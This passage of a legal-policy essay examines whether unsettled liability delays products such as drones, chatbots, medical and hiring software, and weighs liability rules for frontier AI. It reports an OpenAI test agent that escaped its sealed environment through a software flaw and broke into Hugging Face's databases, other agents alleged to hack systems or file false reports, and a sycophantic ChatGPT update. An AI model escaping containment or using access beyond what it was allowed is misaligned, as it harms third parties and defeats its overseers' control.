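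The 1922 model act behind many American state aviation laws similarly allowed flights that didn't interfere with the use of the land, but made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage below. Twenty-three states adopted it, but most later dropped the strict liability, so injured people had to prove negligence.

Wing opened its delivery service in Canberra in April 2019, six months before its American launch, so strict liability didn't keep it out. But Amazon's British tests did not lead to a regular service in the following years, though the law on who pays was fairly clear. Both companies needed a regulator's approval in both places. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of liability from other factors, including demand.

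Strict liability may cost drone companies too little to matter. If one delivery in a million caused $100,000 of damage, paying for all of it would add ten cents to the cost of each delivery, and operators would already owe part of that under negligence law. The trespass rule was a greater threat because a landowner could stop a flight without having suffered any harm.

### Lawsuits and complaints

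On December 21, 2024, drones in a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, collided and fell into the crowd. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The FAA had permitted the show, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

Fox News reported that within days the FAA suspended the waiver that let the operator, Sky Elements, fly at night and over people, and that the company could not legally put on its shows without it. By June 2025 the FAA had authorised it to fly over a theme park in the same city. The boy's mother sued Sky Elements, the city and others in August, alleging negligence and product defects, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap* (2025). She alleges in the complaint that the company had too few backup systems, DroneDJ (2025) reported. So the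 FAA had stopped the shows and let them restart before anyone sued, although the company must have expected a suit from the night of the accident.

This is the most prominent damages suit against a commercial drone operator, and no such suit is known to have changed how companies fly their drones. Others may have settled quietly. Most complaints about delivery drones concern noise, which annoys thousands of people, but each of them could recover little in court.

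It can also be hard to know whom to sue. In November 2026, a Houston newspaper blamed Amazon for drones over the suburb of Spring. DroneXL's *Amazon Blamed for Drone Noise in Spring. Walmart's Wing Flies There* (2026) reports that Amazon's nearest listed hub was 30 miles away, while Wing flies from a Walmart store five miles away.

People who object to the flights have mostly gone to the authorities. Residents of Richardson, a Dallas suburb, protested in September 2026 about noise, low flights and regulators' failure to step in (Rowe, 2026, *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*). That month 15 states and the Texas county that includes Houston sued the FAA, arguing that it didn't properly study the environmental effects before clearing the way for more delivery flights (Ryan, 2026, *States Sue FAA Over Drone Delivery Review*). If they win, the FAA may have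 to redo the review it uses to approve new delivery routes, but Amazon and Wing would owe nothing to the people living under those routes.

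## Chatbots, medical software and hiring tools

A company needs official permission to run driverless taxis in California or to fly delivery drones across a town, but in most places it can put a chatbot online without it. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, calls the regulation of AI models before release "anemic", which leaves injury law as the main legal check. If doubt about liability alone can hold back a product, it should have held back chatbots.

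### Growth while the law stayed open

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its number of users grew steadily while American courts were still deciding whether a chatbot's maker could be liable for an injury.

| Date | OpenAI's weekly users | Where American law stood |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | No court had ruled on a chatbot injury suit |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million | One federal judge had let a product claim go ahead, against Character.AI |
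| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Florida and dozens of private plaintiffs were suing OpenAI, with no verdict yet |

Google did wait to release a chatbot widely. It had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but only small groups of the public could try it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

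The economic models predict this order, in which the firm with less to lose launches first and its rival then stops waiting. But Google attributed its wait to concern for its reputation, which was reasonable. In February 2023, a factual error in an advertisement for Bard helped cut the market value of Google's parent by about $100 billion in a day, roughly 400 times the Key Largo verdict.

Privacy regulators were usually the cause when chatbots arrived late in a particular country. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. Bard reached the European Union two months after it opened in most of the world, because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted answers first.

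### The platform shield

Companies might have launched chatbots because they thought the law protected them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars American courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a forum user posts a dangerous diet, an injured reader generally can't sue the forum. The protection doesn't cover content that the company helped to create, and a chatbot writes its own answers. A developer could argue that the answer only rearranges the user's prompt and other people's text.

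Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* calls the extent of the protection an open question, while Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. Both can be right, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Character.AI did not rely on that defence in the suit over the 14-year-old's suicide. Its motion to dismiss led with the First Amendment, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

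OpenAI doesn't seem to have counted on Section 230's protection either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he didn't think the law was the right framework for AI. OpenAI's user numbers have grown about twelvefold since 2023.

Courts were meanwhile narrowing the legal protection for software that recommends content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so the protection did not cover a suit over the death of a ten-year-old who copied a video. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims over an algorithm's design go ahead.

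Developers can also argue that the design-defect tests don't fit chatbots because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, according to National Law Review. Google similarly argued in a California suit in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" don't suit product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think courts can get past that problem by asking whether the company behaved reasonably or the design was defective, without looking inside the model. They also argue that no single rule will work for all AI, and that courts should apply negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on the use and the harm. If they are right, no single ruling will settle the law, and a company that waited for clarity could wait a very long time.

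### How quickly the suits came

Injury suits came late and then in batches. Seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI on November 6, 2025, when ChatGPT had been public for almost three years. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counts 13 product liability suits against AI companies after those filings, up from six. In February 2026, California put about a dozen of the ChatGPT cases before one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among eight of the cases.

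Stan put the number of suits against OpenAI at more than 20 in June. In September, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 more in one day, alleging that ChatGPT had induced the attack, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). Such jumps mostly reflect when law firms were ready to file, so they are a poor guide to how many people were hurt or when.

Proving causation will be the hard part for most of the families. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people. Some of them would have died even without using a chatbot, and a chatbot may have kept others alive.

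OpenAI could afford to lose many cases. If it paid $10 million, roughly what Cruise reportedly paid the woman its car dragged, in each of 100 cases a year, the $1 billion total would come to about 83 cents per weekly user. Punitive damages could make the total much larger, but OpenAI, like Tesla, has enough customers to spread the cost of almost any single verdict thinly.

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, so one $10 million settlement would have cost it less than 50 cents per user. Four such settlements would have cost $40 million, more than the whole business sold for at auction.

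### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the judge in that case later treated the app as a product. The company announced more safeguards for minors the day she sued. That December, days after two Texas families also sued, it announced a separate model for minors. Teenagers could still have open-ended conversations with the characters until November 2025, 13 months after Garcia's suit.

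Several other things happened just before that change. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from Character.AI in September 2025. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October, and on October 28 a group of senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its restriction the next day. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter, because a defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it.

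Character.AI could move faster when the law was clear. In September 2025, Disney's lawyers demanded that it remove chatbots based on Disney characters, and it did so within about two weeks. Disney clearly owned the characters, whereas Garcia's lawyers had to argue for months about whether the app was a product. Removing some characters was also much cheaper than turning away teenagers.

*AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed its technology, settled several of the suits starting in January 2026. On October 12, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. An earlier Bot Mutiny story on the filing, linked in its *Character.AI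 Bankruptcy* (2026), gave potential litigation as a reason alongside costs. The settlement terms are private, so it is impossible to say how much the suits contributed.

The winning bid at the auction in early December was more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval, which is less than the company's debts. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology and hire the founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. Most of the value had left the company before any court could have ordered it to pay damages. The families avoided the position of Shavell's victims, who sue a firm with too little to pay them, probably mainly because Google was also a defendant.

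Whatever effect liability had on Character.AI as a company, its service will remain available to adults under its new owner, without the accounts or data of users under 18. A bankruptcy filing pauses most private suits against a company, and a buyer usually takes the assets free of old claims. State officials have more room to act than private plaintiffs. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general warned the court of "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" in any sale, Bot Mutiny reports.

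### OpenAI and its younger users

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about killing himself. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September.

This is the best example of a chatbot company changing its product soon after a suit. But The New York Times published a long account of Adam's conversations on the day his parents sued, so the effects of the suit and the article can't be separated. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the deaths on September 5. They also had to decide whether to let it restructure as a more conventional company, which gave them leverage that no family had. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry on September 11 that included OpenAI, and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate on September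 16.

| Change | Injury suits before it | Other pressure before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | None over a death linked to ChatGPT | Days of complaints from users |
| OpenAI adds parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine suit, one month earlier | Press, two attorneys general, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Several, the first 13 months earlier | Press, the same inquiry, a new California law, a Senate bill |
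| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Dozens, plus Florida's | State chatbot laws and a warning from 42 attorneys general |

Embarrassment in front of customers costs a company money immediately, so it can prompt quick action even without an injury suit. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that users mocked it online, and OpenAI began removing the update within about four days.

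Suits probably contributed to the other changes partly by making information public. Families obtain the chat logs, their lawyers quote them in the complaint, and reporters and legislators then repeat the quotes. California's law took effect in January 2026, and White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* lists similar laws in Washington and Oregon. The warning letter from 42 attorneys general went to 13 companies, including several that no family had sued, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *tort case tracker*. Without the suits, legislators and attorneys general might have had fewer stories to respond to.

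On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. A state alleging deception usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death, the two questions on which the families could lose. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants rules covering every AI company.

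Counting Florida's earlier case, nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims, and they may disagree. The newer suits can't have prompted ChatGPT for Teens, which came two months before them, though Florida's might have contributed to it.

None of this has visibly slowed OpenAI's releases. In their complaints, the states accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and they warn of agents that commit computer crimes. OpenAI was already rolling out Dots, agents that act on a user's behalf, when the states sued, and seven weeks later it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. No court is known to have ordered a chatbot off the market over an injury. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes nonprofit groups' requests for a halt to all frontier development.

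The lawsuits and the pressure around them led to a redesign that limited the product for minors but left adults with nearly all of it.

### Terms, disclaimers and human sign-off

Chatbot companies also try to leave losses with the people who use their products. Under OpenAI's terms of use, customers agree not to treat an answer as their only source of truth, and OpenAI's liability to each customer is capped at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit partly by arguing that Adam had broken the terms by using ChatGPT while under 18 without a parent's consent and by working around safety features.

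These terms are weakest in the cases that might cost the most. Courts often release minors from contracts, and a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. A man in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself, and her estate blames ChatGPT. She hadn't accepted OpenAI's terms, nor had the victims in Tumbler Ridge. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman is suing Elon Musk's AI company because strangers used its chatbot to turn photographs of her into sexual images. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she sued only the chatbot's maker, not the users who typed the requests.

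A disclaimer helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled that a false ChatGPT answer about a radio host wasn't defamatory, partly because OpenAI warned users about mistakes. Ryan and colleagues consider the ruling narrow, since the journalist who got the answer knew it was false and never published it. According to Mealey's (2026), a Delaware judge has allowed a defamation claim against Google by Robert Starbuck, who says its AI gave millions of people false information about him. A warning protects a company less when so many people may have believed the answer.

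Professional users take on much more of the risk. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined lawyers who filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI wasn't involved. Restrepo and colleagues point out that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for all of it, whatever tool wrote the draft.

They also argue that sign-off is a weak safeguard, because a long run of correct output makes the reader relax just before an invented case appears. Their evidence is a mathematical model with one simplified component and hand-picked numbers, so it shows only that output can switch suddenly from correct to invented. The court record is more convincing, since lawyers in several countries have kept filing invented cases despite the well-publicised sanctions in *Mata*. Sign-off reliably moves the loss onto the professional, but it prevents errors only if the professional checks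 every line.

### Medical software

Most software that diagnoses disease needs clearance from the FDA. A 2016 law exempts some tools that only advise doctors, provided the doctor can check the basis for the advice. A doctor usually decides how to act on the software's output, and can be liable for careless treatment whatever the software recommended.

The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, mostly for reading medical images. Far fewer were in regular use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found that only two kinds, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 billed uses over about five years. Insurers' payment rules explain this low use at least as well as liability does, because a hospital is unlikely to buy a tool it can't bill for.

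In 2018, the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the software's mistakes and took out malpractice insurance. Like Mercedes with its Level 3 system, the company launched once the regulator allowed it to, even though it would be responsible for errors.

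General chatbots reached patients without going through a regulator or a doctor. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That month it launched a dedicated health service, which it said was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker says it is for, so such a statement can keep a product outside FDA review as well as put responsibility on the user. The doctors who told the American Medical Association that they rarely use AI for diagnosis may still see patients who have already asked a chatbot.

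Courts will have to decide how much legal weight that label carries. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose allege that ChatGPT advised the combination of drugs, and their suit includes a claim of practising medicine without a licence. If that claim succeeds, the developer would have duties closer to a doctor's, despite lacking medical training and a licence.

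Medical software shows the clearest shift of form in AI software. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals needs evidence and clearance, while a company that answers the same question through a chatbot needs only a disclaimer that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The clearance requirement is the main reason for this gap, but unsettled liability hasn't closed it.

### Hiring tools and the Workday case

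Employers use software to sort, score and reject job applications. In the United States, this software almost never needs a regulator's approval before use, though New York City has required yearly bias audits of some tools since July 2023. That rule has had little effect. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found only 18 audits on the websites of 391 employers.

Discrimination law has covered employers for decades, but it was unclear whether it also covered the companies that make hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was turned down each time. He sued Workday in 2023. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent.

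In May 2025, the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claims. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. The judge has also rejected the argument that the age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026).

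Workday lost these rulings, so lower expected liability can't explain its later expansion. In 2024, while Mobley's suit was pending, Workday bought HiredScore, which makes software for ranking candidates. In August 2025, three months after the ruling on other applicants, Workday agreed to buy Paradox, whose chatbot screens and schedules applicants. By then the judge had also extended the case to people screened with HiredScore's tools.

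Workday is only one company, and because the rulings were preliminary, it may expect to win. Its customers also save a lot of labour by automating the first screening of applicants, and that demand can outweigh a large legal bill. The rulings may matter more to those customers. Ryan and colleagues conclude that neither the employer nor the vendor can escape liability by blaming the other, which leaves employers exposed just as insurers exclude AI from standard policies.

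In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI challenged the law in 2026, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the challenge. The state agreed to suspend enforcement, and in May legislators moved to replace the duty of care with a narrower duty to notify and disclose. The original duty never took effect, so it can't have slowed any launch.

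### Copyright

In copyright, by comparison, the plaintiffs were well funded and the possible damages were enormous. AI companies trained their models on books, articles, music and pictures without permission, while nobody knew whether American law allowed it. That depends on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying and which judges decide case by case. By mid-February 2026, plaintiffs around the world had filed 107 copyright suits against AI companies, but courts had made only seven decisions on training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *map of ai copyright lawsuits*. By May 23, there were 113 suits in the United States alone.

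Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books in 2021 and 2022, before it sold any products. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

American law allows a copyright owner to claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copied, without proving any actual loss. For 500,000 works, that is between $375 million and $75 billion, and a fair use ruling could have reduced it to zero. In the model of waiting, such a wide range is a strong reason to hold back. But Anthropic was a young start-up when it took the books, and it could have lost at most a small fraction of $75 billion then. By the time it had to pay, it could afford the $1.5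 billion. A firm that had waited for an appeals ruling would still have been waiting in late August 2026, when, according to Ryan and colleagues, no federal appeals court had ruled on AI training and fair use.

The 2025 ruling was also a moderate defeat, like the one that ends the wait in the economic models. Anthropic kept releasing new models afterwards, as it had before, so it had not been holding back a launch. Companies did change how they get training material. The music generators Suno and Udio settled with record labels in deals that included licences, and large content owners are increasingly selling access to their work.

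Richer companies were somewhat more careful at the start. In January 2023, Google researchers described a music generator, MusicLM, but said they had no plans to release it, citing the risk of misappropriating creative work among other concerns. Google let the public try it four months later. Adobe launched its image generator in March 2023 and promoted it as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures. Both responses fit the theory that firms with more to lose take more care when the law is unclear, but Google's delay lasted only months and Adobe's safer design caused no apparent delay.

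## What the evidence means for liability rules on frontier AI

No jury is known to have ruled on an injury involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scholars and legislators are proposing liability rules anyway, because the first verdicts could come only after a disaster. The record of cars, drones and chatbots gives some idea of how developers would respond to such rules. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, which showed what current law can and can't do.

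### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well an agent could hack. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The test was supposed to be sealed and offline, but the agent found a software flaw, got out and entered the databases of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

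Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but not which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agent escaped around July 9. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of July 18 and told Hugging Face on July 20, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI (Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*).

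Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* considers a very similar case, in which a malfunctioning model keeps entering a company's database. The company loses no data but spends heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. American tort law offers no remedy for this. Negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, and in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) California's highest court held that unwanted emails were not trespass because they hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. Product liability wouldn't clearly help either, because it generally applies to products a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was running these models internally.

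Hugging Face would have a better claim if the agent damaged its systems or data. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose test model writes a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable for careless testing under existing law. The July agent escaped in much the same way, but the victim's recovery depends on how much damage the agent did.

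State officials don't need to prove that kind of damage. ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Investigates OpenAI Over Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the incident, and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

Four nonprofit groups list more incidents in a November lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote count data. None of these victims seems likely to win large damages, so incidents that worry safety researchers may cost a developer little in court.

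### Ramakrishnan's case for regulation as well as negligence

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in The Wall Street Journal that AI regulation should build on injury law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026 he thought these capabilities were emerging and that liability could not be the main safeguard.

He argues that under existing law, developers owe the same duty of reasonable care as anyone whose activities foreseeably endanger others. That duty covers internal tests, free releases and poor protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Product liability may not cover any of these because no sale takes place.

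A victim still has to prove carelessness, which is expensive when the evidence and most of the experts are inside the industry. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. If a chatbot urges a suicidal teenager to kill himself, the family could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Courts already allow this inference for some products and accidents. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, says that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without studying its software.

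Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to cover acts by agents that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them. A developer that carelessly released a fraudulent sales agent would then owe the customer compensation, and careless handling of an agent that breaks into a database could give the database's owner a claim.

However, he thinks that any form of liability gives developers a reason not to learn about their own risks. A company that tests for a danger creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators in other dangerous industries often require such tests anyway. Frontier developers face little of that pressure, and they hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do.

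The break-in shows why this matters. OpenAI's own logs connected it to Hugging Face, and a developer with worse logs might never have found out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to trace. A developer can record how people use a model on its own servers, but not what they do with a downloaded copy. If a hacker uses a downloaded copy, the victim may never be able to show which model it was. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make open-weight release, the riskier kind, more attractive.

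Liability can also make a developer more reckless after an accident. If it faces a claim it can't pay, it has less to lose from a second accident and may race to build something profitable enough to save itself.

Ramakrishnan considers several laws that might help. A developer could owe extra damages if it hadn't looked for a harm, disclosed it or hired independent auditors, and its directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts these would be enough, and concludes that government or independent experts need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

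The weakest part of this argument is the evidence that liability suppresses testing. Nobody has counted the tests AI developers chose not to run. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one had reached that point, even though more than 20 suits were pending against the company by then. Lawsuits also uncover facts. An expert in the Key Largo case recovered crash data that Tesla had denied having, and the Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week. But plaintiffs find such evidence after someone has died, and they look for dangers they already suspect, so lawsuits wouldn't help much with a danger nobody has tested for.

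### Strict liability and near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, defends liability as the main tool. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) objects to negligence because courts applying it ask narrow questions. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm even if it had followed those practices, so it would have to weigh for itself whether to build the system.

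Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill along these lines. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable online business, and it sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides its actions. The developer would pay if neither the user nor a company that modified the agent intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil also argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because developers' costs rise only if the harm happens, whereas a regulator has to judge the danger in advance.

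Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. Courts have said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling a model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent, a defence that would invite punitive damages. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

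He also thinks strict liability would discourage useful products. A model that teaches programming well will sometimes teach a future hacker, and a good medical chatbot will sometimes give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The developer collects only part of the benefit from correct answers. If it had to pay for every bad outcome, it might make the model refuse questions that people would be better off having answered.

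His last objection concerns harms too large for anyone to pay. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets can release a model cautiously, with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or more profitably, with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $5 billion either way, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the cautious release gives it some chance of owing nothing if the damage occurs. A jury probably wouldn't call a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage reasonable, but the developer would gain $500 million in expectation from raising its chance of winning in court by ten percentage points.

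Weil proposes to address such harms with punitive damages for near misses. When a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion. Punitive damages of $50 billion for the smaller accident would make the developer's expected payment equal that loss, and the developer would pay while it still had money.

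This is the only liability proposal here that would charge for the largest harms before they happen, but it gives up the advantage Weil claims for liability because the court would have to decide how likely the catastrophe was, which experts disagree about. If the jury put the chance at 0.01% instead of 1%, the award would fall from $50 billion to $500 million. Punitive damages also normally require outrageous or reckless conduct, and many states cap them. Three attorneys general say the cap in the Key Largo case is three times the compensation. Under a cap like that, a near miss that did $20 million of damage could bring at most $60 million in punitive damages, and a break-in that did no legally recognised damage would bring none.

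Strict liability for AI makers would probably have to come from legislators. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

### Bills that would make developers pay

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two bills for states to adopt. One would impose strict liability for catastrophes (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026)), and the other would settle the old question of whether software is a product (*Frontier AI Product Liability Act*).

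| | Catastrophe bill | Product bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Any harm that the state's product liability law covers |
| What the victim must prove | The model caused the harm | The model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who can owe money | Frontier developers only | Developers, distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm |
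| Open-weight models | Developer owes for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release | Developer still counts as the manufacturer, unless someone else's unforeseeable change caused the harm |

Under either bill, a developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. California adopted a similar rule in 2025. Both bills would also cancel contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability.

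The product bill addresses part of Ramakrishnan's worry about testing. Poor testing would count as evidence that a model is defective, so skipping tests would no longer be the legally safer choice. Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume that missing records were unfavorable to the developer. A human override that nobody could realistically use wouldn't excuse the developer, which would make it harder to leave the loss with an employee who approves hundreds of outputs a day.

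The catastrophe bill exempts companies that deploy, host or distribute models, much as the Biomaterials Act protected suppliers of implant materials. The product bill can instead make them pay the victim's whole loss if they contributed to it, though they could then recover part of it from the other contributors. Its definition of a distributor includes companies that host models, so Hugging Face, the victim in July, could be a defendant in another case. A host that earns very little from a risky model has the same reason to drop it that DuPont had to stop supplying implant makers.

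The AI LEAD Act, a similar Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but its supporters can reintroduce it. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI, though the Democratic takeover might change that.

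The European Union is further ahead. Its revised product liability directive, which covers software, applies from December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They will presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, which is close to the inference Ramakrishnan wants American courts to draw. Victims can sue the EU importer or representative of a maker based outside the EU.

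The directive has large gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. National parliaments must write it into their own law by the same date. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

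The directive's start date won't give economists the clean legal change they lack for AI, because the directive removes some uncertainty while raising what companies should expect to pay, and the EU has also begun enforcing its AI Act. If a company holds back a model in Europe in 2027, it will be hard to tell which law was responsible.

### Immunity, contracts and waiting

Some proposals would reduce liability for developers that accept outside oversight. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with immunity for developers that accept outside audits and disclose the findings. In principle, immunity removes the reason to hide risks. California's SB 813 proposed a similar shield for developers that comply with third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

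In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional), Dean Ball describes two possible bargains. Developers could accept a regulator like the FDA in return for immunity or firm limits on what they owe. Or they could earn protection by following industry best practices. Under this second bargain, a start-up with a different approach could ignore those practices and rely on insurance.

Congress has made bargains like these before, but the medical devices and aircraft it shielded from liability had already passed federal review. The public benefit of a shield depends on the quality of the check that comes with it, and New York City's audit rule for hiring software shows how little an audit rule can do by itself.

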